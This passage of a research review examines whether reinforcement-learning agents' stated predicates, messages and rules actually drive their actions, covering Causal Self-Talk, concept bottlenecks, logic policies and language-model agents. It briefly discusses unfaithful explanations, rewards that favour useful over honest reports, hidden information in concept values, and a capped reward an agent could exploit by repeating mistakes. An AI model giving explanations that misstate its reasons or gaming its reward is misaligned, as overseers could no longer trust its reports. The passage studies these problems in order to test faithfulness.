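Veronese and colleagues also tested each predicate by randomly changing the values inside it, for example from "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf", and recalculating the activation rate. The rate fell most for the predicates about the agent's load and the requested shelves. It fell least for the predicate about the other agent, and they suggest this predicate could be dropped. They changed only the rules, not the agent or its recorded actions, so the test identifies the predicates that the rules need to match the recordings, and the agent itself may rely on others.

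Rules that match an agent's recorded actions are still useful evidence of which predicates it uses if the recordings include situations where different predicates would lead to different actions, such as when colours are swapped.

### Agents with the same rules and different behaviour

Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, tested whether agents with similar rules also behave alike. Eight agents learned CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Each state consists of four numbers. Liu divided the range of each number into four parts, which gives 256 boxes, and used the same boxes for every agent. A rule assigns an action to a box. Liu accepted a rule if, during training, the agent had taken that action at least eight times in that box and in at least 70 per cent of its visits to that box.

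Two of the agents had rules for 77 of the same boxes, and their rules gave the same action in every one. These shared rules made up 58 per cent of the distinct rules in the two sets combined. Yet when Liu collected 10,000 new states, half from each agent's own attempts, the two agents chose the same action in only 51.38 per cent of them. Always guessing the more common action of the agent being tested would have been right 51.32 per cent of the time. On the same test episodes, one agent kept the pole up for the full 500 steps and the other for an average of 131.

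Liu suggests the boxes may be too coarse. Two agents can both prefer "left" in a box overall yet disagree on most of the exact states inside it. The agents also behaved very differently in each other's usual states. In the 5,000 states from the weaker agent's attempts, the stronger agent chose one action 4,994 times, while the weaker one split its choices almost evenly.

A further explanation is that the rules came from actions taken during training, when the agents were still learning and partly acted at random, while in the comparison each finished network took its preferred action. Liu found that this difference had a large effect in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part arm and the worst possible score is −500. A controller that combined the rules of all eight agents scored −443 when the rules came from training actions. The score improved to −142 when Liu labelled the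 same recorded states with the networks' preferred actions.

Liu measured this kind of agreement for only one pair of agents. The result shows that agents with largely overlapping rules can still behave differently, but one pair is too few to estimate how often this happens.

Another of Liu's experiments tests the rules more strictly by having them act in the agent's place. Eight more CartPole agents trained under rules derived from their own earlier behaviour. Liu then tested each agent twice, once with its rules overriding the network wherever a rule applied and once with the network alone. If the rules described the network well, the override should have made little difference. But adding the rules lowered one agent's score from 486 to 96 and raised another's from 218 to 500.

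The result is less surprising given how these rules arose. During training, the rules forced the agent to take certain actions, and the system then counted those actions as new evidence for the rules. On average, 68 per cent of the observations behind the final rules came from forced actions. The system never withdrew a rule, because the agent had no opportunity to act against one. A self-explanation that guides training could generate its own supporting evidence in the same way.

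A causal description of an agent still needs such tests. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns a causal graph that connects human-readable features with an agent's behaviour. Its evaluation covers how well the graph predicts that behaviour and how well the method recovers causal structure. The paper leaves for future work letting experts edit the graph and simulate the resulting changes in the policy.

### Finding a predicate inside the network

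Researchers can also examine the internal activity of the agent's network with a *probe*, or decoder, a small model that learns to predict some fact from that activity. For the block-pushing robot, they could record the policy network's activity in many states and train a probe to predict whether block_at_yellow is true.

*Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz, 2022) emphasises that a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy uses it. A robot that chooses its actions by place still receives the positions of the coloured regions, and its network may pass them from layer to layer without using them to choose an action. The probe could then be almost perfectly accurate about a predicate that has no effect on the arm.

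The result would be even less informative for Zha and colleagues' robots, because the robots' policies already receive every predicate's truth value as input.

A failed probe is also weak evidence, because the network may lack the information or may store it in a form that a small probe can't decode.

Unlike a probe, SE-Net doesn't take the policy network's internal activity as input, so its output can't show what information the policy has kept or how it uses that information.

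### Correlational and causal faithfulness

Roy and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent's report of a value z, such as "the duck is in the blue room", can match its behaviour.

*Correlational faithfulness* is how consistent the agent's behaviour is with z. If the agent reports the blue room and then goes there, the report is faithful in this sense.

*Causal faithfulness* is the degree to which an agent's behaviour changes to match its report when someone edits the report. If a researcher replaces "blue" with "red" in the report, a causally faithful agent goes to the red room.

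Neither definition requires the report to be true of the environment. If an agent remembers a duck in the blue room, reports that the duck is there and goes to find it, the report correctly states what guided the agent even if the duck has since moved.

The second definition is stricter. If the colours are fixed, a robot that chooses by location always acts consistently with a report of "yellow", but changing the report to "blue" might not change its behaviour.

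### Why a decoder fails the causal test

Roy and colleagues study agents with a memory. At each step, the agent combines its memory m_t with a new observation x_{t+1}, and its policy π depends on the result:

m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, m_t)

π_t = h(m_t)

A decoder reads the memory and produces a message z_t. Neither of these equations depends on z_t, so changing the message cannot change the action. The decoder's causal faithfulness is therefore no better than chance, even if its messages are accurate.

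The obvious repair is to feed the message back to the agent:

m_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_t)

The message could now affect behaviour, but the agent gains little from using it, because the decoder made the message from the memory m_t, which the agent still has. If m_t already contains the duck's location, a message stating it is redundant. In experiments by Roy and colleagues, this change raised causal faithfulness only slightly above chance.

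A message influences behaviour when it contains something its receiver can't find out otherwise. In a separate experiment by Liu, one agent saw a label and sent a message to a second agent, which had to identify the label without seeing it. The receiver was right 99.9 per cent of the time with the true message, 50.3 per cent with a shuffled one and 50 per cent with none. Replacing the message while holding everything else fixed changed the probability of the receiver's action by 0.998 on average. In an earlier version of the game, the agents could get the highest reward by always making the same choice, and they learned to do that without communicating.

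### How Causal Self-Talk works

Causal Self-Talk creates a similar need for information within a single agent. During training, it sometimes replaces the agent's current memory with an older one from the same episode but keeps the current message:

m̃_{t+1} = f([x_{t+1}, z_t], m_{t′}), where t′ is earlier than t

Suppose the agent finds a certain duck in the blue room at step 200, and at step 300 its memory resets to its initial state. The agent forgets the duck but still receives the message from step 300. If that message includes the blue room, the agent can go straight there, provided it has learned to use the message.

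Roy and colleagues tested three ways of training the agent to respond well after a reset.

In reinforcement learning (CST-RL), the reset happens while the agent is acting, and the agent then continues with its old memory and the message. It learns to use the message from the usual reward. In the experiments, a reset occurred with probability 0.03 at each step.

**Memory reconstruction (CST-MR).** The system simulates resets in recorded attempts. It trains the agent to rebuild the memory it would have had without the reset, by minimising

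L_MR = ‖m̃_{t+1} − m_{t+1}‖²

**Policy distillation (CST-PD).** The system again uses recorded attempts, but the agent only has to recover its original behaviour. It minimises

L_PD = Σ γ(Δt) · D_KL(π_{t+Δt} ‖ π̃_{t+Δt})

where π is the policy without the reset and π̃ is the policy after it. D_KL measures how much the two sets of action probabilities differ and is zero if they are identical. The sum covers a number of steps after the reset, and γ(Δt) sets how much each of them counts.

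The second and third versions need no extra attempts at the task, because the system can simulate many resets in one recording. The third also allows the rebuilt memory to take any form, as long as the agent acts as before.

### The duck experiment

The test task, DaxDucks, takes place in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each with walls of a different colour. Every outer room contains an identical duck with one of four made-up tags: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork".

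The agent starts each trial in the central room with an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai." It can read a duck's tag only by entering the duck's room and looking at the duck. Touching any duck ends the trial, and the agent earns a reward if that duck was the right one. The tags usually stay the same in the next trial, but the system shuffles them with probability 0.1. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, so an agent that remembers the tags can collect many more ducks.

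The agent's messages took one of two forms. In the *one-hot* form, the message gave a room for each of the four tags. In the language form, it was a sentence about the tag in the current instruction, such as "The gavagai is in the blue room." The researchers trained both kinds of message on the ducks' true locations.

Correlational faithfulness was measured when the agent was in the central room, as the probability its message gave to the room it visited next. Causal faithfulness was measured by starting each trial with an inserted message that placed the requested duck in a random room, and recording how often the agent went to that room first. An agent that ignored the message would do so about a quarter of the time.

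With one-hot messages, Causal Self-Talk had about the same correlational faithfulness as the ordinary decoders, but its causal faithfulness was much higher in all three versions. Checking only whether the agents' behaviour matched their messages would have missed this difference.

| Method | Causal faithfulness, one-hot messages | Causal faithfulness, language messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoder | No causal path | No causal path |
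| Decoder with its output fed back | Slightly above chance | Well below CST-RL |
| CST-RL | Much higher, and the best overall | Much higher |
| CST-PD | Much higher | Moderately higher |
| CST-MR | Much higher | Ineffective, or harmful to learning the task |

The language results were weaker overall. Roy and colleagues think this may be because a sentence gives the location of only one tag, while a one-hot message gives the locations of all four.

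They also checked whether people could use the messages to help the agent. They shuffled the tags before every trial, so that the agent's memory was of little use, and then inserted the ducks' true locations into the messages. The agents trained with Causal Self-Talk used this information to earn more reward, and CST-RL again worked best.

### What the reset leaves open

In all of these experiments, Roy and colleagues reset the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode. They did this during training, and they also had to do it for an inserted message to be effective. The results therefore show that an agent without its recent memories follows the message. With its memory intact, the agent may rely on what it remembers and ignore the message, as with the decoder whose output is fed back.

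This matters because people usually want to know why an agent did something in normal operation. Suppose the memory and the message both contain "blue room". The reset experiment shows that the message would have been enough to send the agent there, but it can't show which of the two did so this time.

A stronger test would change the message but not the agent's memory. The result would be hard to interpret if the two disagreed, since an agent with good evidence in its memory might reasonably discount the message. Roy and colleagues propose, but did not test, training with resets to various earlier times so that the agent learns to combine a message with information already in its memory.

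Returning to the start also means the message has to contain everything the agent needs. Four locations are enough for DaxDucks, but a household robot would need a far longer message. If the message left out the cup in the robot's hand, the robot would have to act without knowing the cup was there.

CST-RL's reward may also favour useful messages over honest ones. In DaxDucks the two coincide, because knowing where the duck is helps the agent collect it, but Roy and colleagues warn that this may not hold in other tasks. CST-PD is safer in this respect because it trains the agent to continue its existing behaviour.

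Causal Self-Talk also changes the agent it is supposed to explain. It teaches the agent to act on its own messages, much as explanations taught agents to follow the named features in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. This isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent that acts on its reports is easier to check and control. But the method can't show what an existing agent was already doing.

The messages describe only where the agent believes the ducks are, not its goals or plans, which a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might need. It is also not known how well the method works without true labels to train the messages on, and there appears to be no published replication in other reinforcement-learning agents. Later work has applied similar tests to language models, for example by changing one factor in a prompt and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it, as in *Training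 Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

### A test for SERLfD

Whether SERLfD's weights can be causally faithful depends on how the robot uses them. If they only shape the reward, changing a weight after training cannot affect how the arm moves, and neither can changing an ordinary decoder's message.

If the weights are part of the policy's input, one can change them and see whether the action changes. Zha and colleagues do not report such a test in their paper or its appendix. The closest evidence they give is that the weights matched the order in which two agents pushed the objects when the colours were fixed. This evidence of faithfulness is correlational and comes from one example per agent.

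A direct test could exchange the weights for colours and places:

1. Keep the trained policy and SE-Net fixed, and start an episode with the block and the ring outside both regions.
2. At every step, let SE-Net calculate its weights as usual.
3. Exchange the weight of block_at_yellow with that of block_at_L1, and the weight of ring_at_blue with that of ring_at_L2.
4. Give the policy the exchanged weights, with the true state and the true predicate values.
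5. Record where the robot takes each object, and compare this with the same starting position without the exchange.

The exchange has to happen at every step, because otherwise SE-Net would restore the original weights on the next step. If the colour weights were high and the policy uses the weights as their labels suggest, the results should depend on the layout.

| Layout | Without the exchange | With the exchange |
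|---|---|---|
| L2 is yellow, L1 is blue | Block to L2, ring to L1 | Block to L1, ring to L2 |
| L1 is yellow, L2 is blue | Block to L1, ring to L2 | The same |

The second layout is a useful control because the numbers in the input change just as they do in the first, but the destinations they refer to stay the same. If the robot fails in both layouts, the unusual input probably caused the failure. The policy may never have received such weights during training, so it would also help to try random changes of the same size. The test would provide evidence of causal faithfulness if the robot took the objects to the opposite regions in the first layout and still completed the task in the second.

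The effect may be small because the weights, like a message made from the agent's own memory, give the policy no new information. But ready-made weights may be easier to use than the raw state, which would fit with the faster learning of the agents that received them.

### Separating the report from the reason

Even if the exchange made no difference, the robot might still rely on colour. The policy might ignore the weights and find the yellow region from the raw positions in its input. SE-Net's report would then describe the robot correctly, even though the robot didn't use it. Changing different parts of the input can distinguish between these possibilities.

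| What to change | What to leave alone | What a matching change in behaviour would show |
|---|---|---|
| The utility weights | The state and the truth values | The policy uses the report |
| The truth value of block_at_yellow | The state and the weights | The policy uses the predicate it was given |
| The positions of the coloured regions | L1, L2 and the objects | The robot goes by colour, by whatever route |

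The change in the last row is the colour swap, with the truth values and weights recalculated for the new layout. The swap also works as a test for the version of SERLfD in which the weights only shape the reward. So even if a report has no effect on the robot, one can check it by changing the fact it refers to instead of the report itself.

The second row is harder to interpret because the input contradicts itself if block_at_yellow becomes true while the raw positions show the block in the middle of the table. If the robot keeps pushing, it may have relied on the positions, and if it turns to the ring, it may have relied on the predicate. Either result would show which source has more influence when they conflict, but the robot could still combine them in ordinary states.

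SERLfD might be able to force its policy to use the weights, as Causal Self-Talk does. The policy has no memory to reset, but training could sometimes hide the positions of the coloured regions, so the policy would need another way to determine which region is yellow. A high weight on block_at_L2 would help if SE-Net assigned it only when L2 was yellow. A high weight on block_at_yellow wouldn't identify the region, because all ten predicates are false at the start of an episode under both layouts.

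Training the weights to be useful in this situation could therefore make the explanation worse. The robot would be more likely to follow its report, but the report would name the place when the task is about colour. To avoid this, the vocabulary would need to include the layout, with predicates such as yellow_is_L1, and the policy would need to receive its information only through the predicates. Researchers could then switch off or reverse a single predicate without leaving the same information available in the raw state.

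## Can an agent be built so that its stated predicates must drive its actions?

If a policy receives only the values of human-readable concepts, it must base every decision on them. Such an agent never has another source of information, whereas Causal Self-Talk resets an agent's memory only occasionally.

### Concept bottleneck policies

A *concept bottleneck policy* has two parts. A concept predictor g turns the state, often an image, into a list of concept values, and an action selector f turns those values into action probabilities:

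π(s) = f(g(s))

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, describe the usual way to train both parts together, which is to minimise

L = L_RL + λL_C

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from their labels, and λ sets how much the labels count. If λ were zero, g could output anything that helped f, and its outputs would not have to match the concepts' names.

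The block-pushing robot's ten predicates would make a poor bottleneck because they don't distinguish the two colour layouts at the start of an episode. Adding yellow_is_L1 would give f the block's destination, but not its current position or how far the gripper has to move. Bottleneck policies therefore often include numeric concepts such as coordinates. The *Pong* agent of Ye and colleagues has seven concepts, which would become 1,848 predicates if every possible value had its own yes-or-no statement.

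Since f takes only the concept values as input, a person can correct a wrong one while the agent is running. Ye and colleagues tried this in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Changing only the value for whether the door was open changed the agent's action, so that concept is decision-driving in the sense used here. In another test, they corrupted each concept with probability 0.2 and then corrected the concepts one by one. The reward rose as they corrected more of them.

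The output of the selector f may still not depend on most of the concepts. If f is a neural network, people have to vary each concept's value to find out which ones it uses.

### A shortcut in *Pong*

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made f readable as well. Their agents, called SCoBots, list the objects on the screen with their properties. Fixed functions then calculate relations between the objects, such as distances, and a decision tree chooses the action from these values. The researchers train a small neural network as f, fit the tree to its decisions, and then use the tree in its place to play the game. A path through the tree is therefore the actual computation behind a move. In *Skiing*, for example, one agent steered right because the horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels.

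In *Pong*, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. The computer opponent follows the ball with a small delay, so its paddle's height correlates at 0.996 with the ball's. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable guide.

To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots agent's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary deep networks, although heat maps had marked the ball and both paddles as important to those networks. The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

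A comparison of won and lost points would probably have missed this shortcut, because the paddle and the ball are at nearly the same height in almost every state. The shortcut was visible in the tree because each test in a tree must specify the value it checks.

SCoBots read object positions from the game's memory, so the positions have almost no errors. Delfosse and colleagues also simulated a worse detector, which missed 5 per cent of objects and shifted the rest by a few pixels. With this detector, agents that used a neural network as f learned about as well as before in every game except *Kangaroo*, but the test didn't include the trees. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes a later version whose object detector learns without labels.

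### The cost of labels

Training g and f together requires concept labels for every state the agent meets. In the five environments of Ye and colleagues, that meant between 1 and 15 million labels. Their method, LICORICE, needed 300 to 5,000. It repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays with its current policy and keeps a random selection of the states it visits, so that they aren't near-copies of each other.
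2. The system requests labels for the states on which several concept predictors disagree most, much as Li and Silver's robot chose its questions.
3. The concept predictor g trains on all the labels.
4. The system freezes g while f learns from the reward. A better policy reaches new states, so the loop starts again.

LICORICE reached at least about 99 per cent of the best reward in all five environments. With the same number of labels, the best alternative reached 36 per cent in an image-based version of CartPole and 89 per cent in DoorKey.

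Ye and colleagues also replaced the human labels with answers from GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024. The agents then reached 83 per cent of the best reward in DoorKey and 88 per cent in another grid world, but less than 25 per cent in the other three environments. Newer models may label better. The DoorKey agent earned its reward even though 31 per cent of the concept values it reported and acted on were wrong.

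The more predicates a policy uses, the more likely it also is that at least one is wrong. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained a model of a robot's surroundings with predicates such as whether a mug is in the microwave, and its average accuracy was 91.9 per cent. If a policy used 12 predicates with that accuracy and independent errors, all 12 would be right only 36 per cent of the time.

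### From a rule to an action probability

A *logic policy* also computes its actions from predicates, but it uses weighted rules instead of a tree or a network. In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Luo, 2019), a program generates candidate rules from templates and gives each one a weight. Reinforcement learning then uses gradients to adjust the weights, as it would in a neural network. The rules are *first-order*, so they can contain variables, such as X for any block.

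Two rules for *Kangaroo* from Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, show how such a policy works:

0.74 right :- left_of(player, ladder), same_floor(player, ladder)

0.73 up :- on_ladder(player, ladder), same_floor(player, ladder)

The first means "go right if you are left of a ladder on your floor", with a weight of 0.74. The calculation has four steps, shown here with truth values adapted from an example in the same paper:

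1. A small function for each predicate returns a degree of truth. Suppose same_floor is 0.9, left_of is 0.8 and on_ladder is 0.3.
2. The agent multiplies the conditions of each rule, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for "right" and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for "up".
3. It multiplies each result by the rule's weight, which gives scores of 0.53 and 0.20. If several rules recommend the same action, it takes roughly the highest score.
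4. It converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, e^0.53 / (e^0.53 + e^0.20) ≈ 0.58 for "right" and 0.42 for "up".

Setting on_ladder to 1 and leaving the other values unchanged would raise the score for "up" to 0.66 and make "up" the more likely action. Every step is differentiable, so training can also use the reward to adjust the weight of 0.74.

The last step affects how people should read the weights. With two actions and scores between 0 and 1, softmax can never make an action more than 73 per cent likely, so even when a rule is fully true and has a weight of 1, the agent has at least a 27 per cent chance of taking the other action. Jiang and Luo instead give each action its own score plus an equal share of whatever is missing from 1 if the scores add up to less than 1, and otherwise divide each score by the total. In the example, "right" would get a probability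 of 0.53 + 0.135 ≈ 0.67.

This formula is meant to keep the weights meaningful. If the agent always divided by the total, a rule with a weight of 0.01 could make an action certain when every other score was zero. With this formula, a rule needs a weight near 1 to make an action nearly certain.

The learned rules can reveal gaps in a policy. In one task, the agent had to stack four blocks in a single column. Its main rule, with a weight of 0.903, amounts to moving a block that stands alone on the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high. The rule doesn't apply when all the blocks are on the floor. Every training episode began that way, so the agent had to start with random moves.

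Later methods differ in how they find and weight the rules. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Shindo and colleagues, 2023) uses a trained neural network to guide the search for rules. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) attaches weights to predicates instead of rules, which makes its method faster on large problems. BlendRL gets its rules from a language model, but the model mostly translates, because the prompt already contains each rule in plain English, such as an instruction to go up if the player is on the ladder. The agent's reasons therefore start out as a person's ideas about how to play, and training then sets the weights.

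### Concepts without names

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) derives its concepts from an agent that has already learned to play Go on a 7 × 7 board, so no person has to supply them. An algorithm sorts the agent's internal summaries of many board positions into 64 clusters of similar ones. A new policy then learns to play using only the current position's cluster label, such as C16.

The cluster number is the only description of the board that Pravetz's policy receives, so the design ensures that the concepts drive the agent's behaviour. Pravetz replaced the cluster in each of 500 positions with five alternatives in turn, and the chosen move changed in 69.4 per cent of the 2,500 cases. He takes this as evidence that the concepts drive behaviour, but it measures how often two clusters lead to different moves.

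A second experiment measured how much each cluster matters by making the agent play a random legal move whenever that cluster came up. Without these random moves, the agent won every game.

| Cluster | Share of positions | Loss in win rate | Loss per 1% of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 9.4 points | 0.3 points |
| C16 | 15.4% | 48.2 points | 3.1 points |
| C29 | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 1.5 points |
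| C6 | 4.6% | 7.2 points | 1.6 points |

C47 is the most common cluster, but random moves there did little harm. It may cover positions where many moves are good enough. Each use of C16 mattered about ten times as much as each use of C47. How often a concept appears is therefore a poor measure of its importance. The same caution applies to counting how often a predicate appears in an agent's rules or receives a high weight.

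The losses also depend on what replaces the agent's move. A random move can be disastrous in a position where the right move is obvious. Replacing the agent's move with the one for the most similar other cluster would give a better idea of what the agent gains by telling the two clusters apart. Pravetz describes the 51.8 per cent win rate without C16 as close to a random player's, but his random player won only 3.5 per cent of its games.

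The opponent is also easy to exploit. One faulty version of the policy put every position in the same cluster and still won 97.2 per cent of its games, so a high win rate is weak evidence that the clusters capture good strategy.

The clusters drive decisions, but they aren't stated reasons. "The position is in C16" is a yes-or-no statement, but a Go player can't learn anything about the stones from it. The clusters also depend on the algorithm's random starting point. Groupings from different starting points had an agreement of 0.214, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical.

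Someone could study the positions in C16 and give it a name, such as "a group is in danger". The name would then need its own test. One could edit new positions so that the group becomes safe, with as few other changes as possible, and check whether they leave C16.

### Can concept values carry extra information?

A concept's value can contain information beyond what its name describes, a problem known as *concept leakage*. Suppose g outputs 0.97 for block_at_yellow when the ring is on the left of the table and 0.91 when it is on the right. A person would read both values as "yes", but f could use the difference to find the ring. Training g and f together encourages this because, when the label is "yes", the concept loss is only slightly higher for 0.91 than for 0.97, and the extra information may increase the reward enough to outweigh that difference.

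Some designs give this information a lot of room. In *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents learns unlabelled concepts. Each concept has a probability p of being present, but the later layers receive a whole list of numbers:

c = p c⁺(h) + (1 − p) c⁻(h)

Both c⁺ and c⁻ depend on h, a summary of everything the agent has seen, so c can differ between two situations even when p is 1 in both. The training also rewards concepts from which a decoder can reconstruct the agent's observation. Sun and colleagues use this reward to keep the concepts tied to what the agent sees, but it also encourages each concept to encode more than whether it is present.

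Designers can limit leakage by rounding every predicate to 0 or 1 before f receives it, so that each predicate carries at most one bit. Freezing g while f learns, as LICORICE does, also helps because the reward can no longer train g to hide information in its outputs. Neither step fully prevents leakage. A classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 still passes on extra information if it wrongly reports an open door whenever the agent should turn left.

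One could test for leakage by replacing all the predicted values with the true ones. If f uses the concepts as their names suggest, the agent should do at least as well as before. If its reward falls, f was probably relying on something else in the predicted values.

### Can people read the result?

A transparent policy may still be too large or obscure to understand. SCoBots calculate relations between pairs of objects, and 20 objects form 190 pairs. The full set of relations for *Seaquest* was so large that training took 25 hours, compared with 9 hours after people removed the concepts they considered unnecessary.

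Even a short list can be hard to read. Jiang and Luo let their agent invent helper predicates, so the main stacking rule is move(X,Y) ← pred3(Y), pred4(X,Y). A reader has to work through four more rules to understand it, and Jiang and Luo found no meaningful interpretation for one helper, pred1.

A rule can also sound more decisive than its weight makes it. BlendRL's six movement rules for *Seaquest*, such as "go up if oxygen is low", have weights between 0.21 and 0.24. If the agent applies softmax directly to the six scores, a rule that is completely true raises the probability of its action from 17 to only about 20 per cent, though the code may rescale the scores first.

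People can understand one decision without reading the whole policy, though, because a path through a tree contains only the tests that led to that action. Such a path was enough to expose the shortcut in *Pong*. Removing irrelevant concepts before training, either by hand or with an automatic selection method such as DRS, also makes the tree smaller.

### Does performance fall?

Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) argue in *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designs with built-in explanations often limit what a policy can express. The measured loss in performance varies widely. Higher scores are better in every row of the table.

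| Task | Source | Concepts, rules or clusters | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack four blocks | Jiang and Luo | 0.910 | 0.940 |
| Stack seven blocks after training with four | Jiang and Luo | 0.828 | −0.980 |
| *Pong* | Delfosse and colleagues | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| *Asterix* | Delfosse and colleagues | 5,043 | 2,127 |
| *Boxing* | Delfosse and colleagues | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Go, games won | Pravetz | 99.1% | 98.5% |
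| *Breakout*, points per life | Pravetz | 0.3 | 15.1 |

Some of these comparisons overstate the readable agents' advantage. The network that scored 2,127 in *Asterix* reached 10,433 with an older version of the game and different training settings, so the SCoBots result doesn't show that concepts improve play. Delfosse and colleagues also write that SCoBots match or beat ordinary networks in all nine games tested, but the *Boxing* scores in the table, from agents whose vocabulary people had pruned, contradict this. In the block tasks, the network had never seen the three additional blocks, whereas the rules apply to any block.

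The *Breakout* agent did no better than a random player. It has to know which way the ball is moving, but its clusters combine similar-looking frames that require opposite moves. *Pong* poses much the same problem, but SCoBots play it without this loss because their concepts include the speed and previous positions of objects. The failure in *Breakout* therefore seems to come from missing information, not from the bottleneck itself.

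Jiang and colleagues avoid this drawback by leaving the network unchanged and, after training, searching for formulas that match its neurons' activity. In *Lunar Lander*, one neuron was active when the spacecraft was to the right of the landing pad. When the researchers moved the spacecraft to the left, the neuron switched off and the agent fired a different engine. But every other neuron also received the new position, so the test doesn't establish that this neuron caused the switch in engines.

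### Can a neural network bypass the rules?

Many tasks need quick, precise movements that are hard to write as rules. BlendRL therefore adds an ordinary neural policy that sees the screen directly, and GRAIL also uses rules for only part of its policy. BlendRL's final action probabilities are a mixture:

π = β π_neural + (1 − β) π_logic

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and changes from moment to moment. In *Kangaroo*, it rises when a monkey or a coconut is close and falls when nothing is near the player.

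BlendRL's neural policy makes a large difference to its score. An agent with the same rules but no neural policy scored 3,058 in *Kangaroo* and 64 in *Seaquest*, while BlendRL scored 12,619 and 4,204. Shindo and colleagues had left punching and shooting out of the rules to see whether the network would learn them.

It also means that a rule can describe a decision it didn't produce. When the neural policy was in control, the logic part still gave clear explanations about relevant objects, but it could miss a monkey right beside the player. Shindo and colleagues also prompt a language model to write explanations in full sentences, giving it the task, the facts from the logic part and the action, but not β. If the network moved the player right to escape a monkey, the language model could still write that the agent was heading for a ladder.

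BlendRL partly addresses this by using readable rules to set β as well, so people can see when the network takes over. In both *Kangaroo* and *Seaquest*, this version earned about twice as much reward as one in which a neural network set β.

The mixture also lets us calculate how much of an action's probability came from the rules. Suppose β is 0.8, the network gives "punch" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and the rules give "punch" 0 and "right" 0.6. The final probability of "punch" is 0.72, all of it from the network. The final probability of "right" is 0.20, with 0.08 from the network and 0.12 from the rules, so the rules account for 60 per cent of it. The agent could also choose one of the two policies at random, picking the network with probability β, and take its action from that policy alone. Its behaviour would be statistically the same, and it could record which policy made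 each decision.

Such a record would identify the decisions that the rules can't explain, but it wouldn't explain them. In *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, Xu and Fekri (2021) instead use a high-level agent that sees only which predicates are true and chooses the next subgoal, such as reaching a certain object. Ordinary reinforcement learning then finds the movements that achieve it. The agent also learns rules for what each subgoal requires and changes. It needed roughly 30 to 40 per cent less experience than earlier methods.

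With this arrangement, the block-pushing robot could use yellow_is_L1 to choose between "block to L1" and "block to L2", and leave the pushing to a network that receives only the chosen destination and the positions of the gripper and the objects. The predicate would have to drive the choice of region, because the network would have no access to the colours. The robot still couldn't explain why its gripper approached the block from a particular side.

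## Do agents built on language models state their reasons faithfully?

A language-model agent can write its reasons in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to supply a list of predicates in advance. If the block-pushing robot could write "I am taking the block to L2 because L2 is yellow", it could describe the layout of the colours without a predefined predicate for it. But a language model can usually still draw on its whole prompt when it acts, so it can state one fact as its reason and act on another. SERLfD's policy can similarly draw on the raw positions of the coloured regions.

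### Lessons and predicates from successes and failures

Two methods from 2023 use language to compare successes with failures. In Reflexion, an agent that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. In ExpeL, a language model compares failed attempts with successful ones and writes general lessons, which the agent receives in its prompt for new tasks.

Suppose such an agent learns the lesson "check which region is yellow before you push" and does better afterwards. It may have improved because the lesson identified what mattered, or because it had a longer prompt and perhaps a second try. Comparing agents with and without lessons can't separate these explanations, so researchers would also need to give some agents a false lesson of the same length, such as "check which region is nearer". This control matters because, in the experiment with shuffled records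 of earlier attempts, the records helped about as much when most of their actions were out of order.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, use predicates instead of lessons. In their example, an agent has to buy a lotion of a certain size, scent and price. The predicates for size and scent depend on the agent having chosen the right type of product, while the one for price does not. After each attempt, a second language model reads the record and marks which steps established, broke or repaired each predicate. A fixed formula then measures the agent's progress:

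Φ = (S₁w₁ + S₂w₂ + … + S_M w_M) / M

S is 1 for an established predicate and 0 for any other. The weight w is 1 if none of the predicate's prerequisites is broken. Otherwise w is e^(−λd), where d is the number of links to the nearest broken prerequisite. The reward for each step is the change in Φ.

With λ = 1 and all four predicates established, Φ is 1. If the agent then picks body wash instead of lotion, the product-type predicate contributes 0, size and scent contribute 0.37 each, and price still contributes 1. Φ drops to 0.43, so the agent loses 0.57 for the mistake and regains it by choosing the lotion again.

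This is potential-based shaping, but most of the experiments cap each step's reward at 0.3 in either direction, which breaks the cancellation that keeps shaping from changing the optimal policy. The agent would lose 0.3 for picking body wash, gain 0.3 for removing it and gain 0.25 for choosing the lotion in a separate step, a net gain of 0.25 per round. It could in principle collect more reward by repeating its mistake. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the capped reward preserves the optimal policy.

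The method still worked well. On household tasks in the text game *ALFWorld*, a small model trained with it succeeded 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 86.9 per cent when trained with a similar method on the same budget. For a larger model, the rates were 98.6 and 98.1 per cent. Each figure comes from a single training run.

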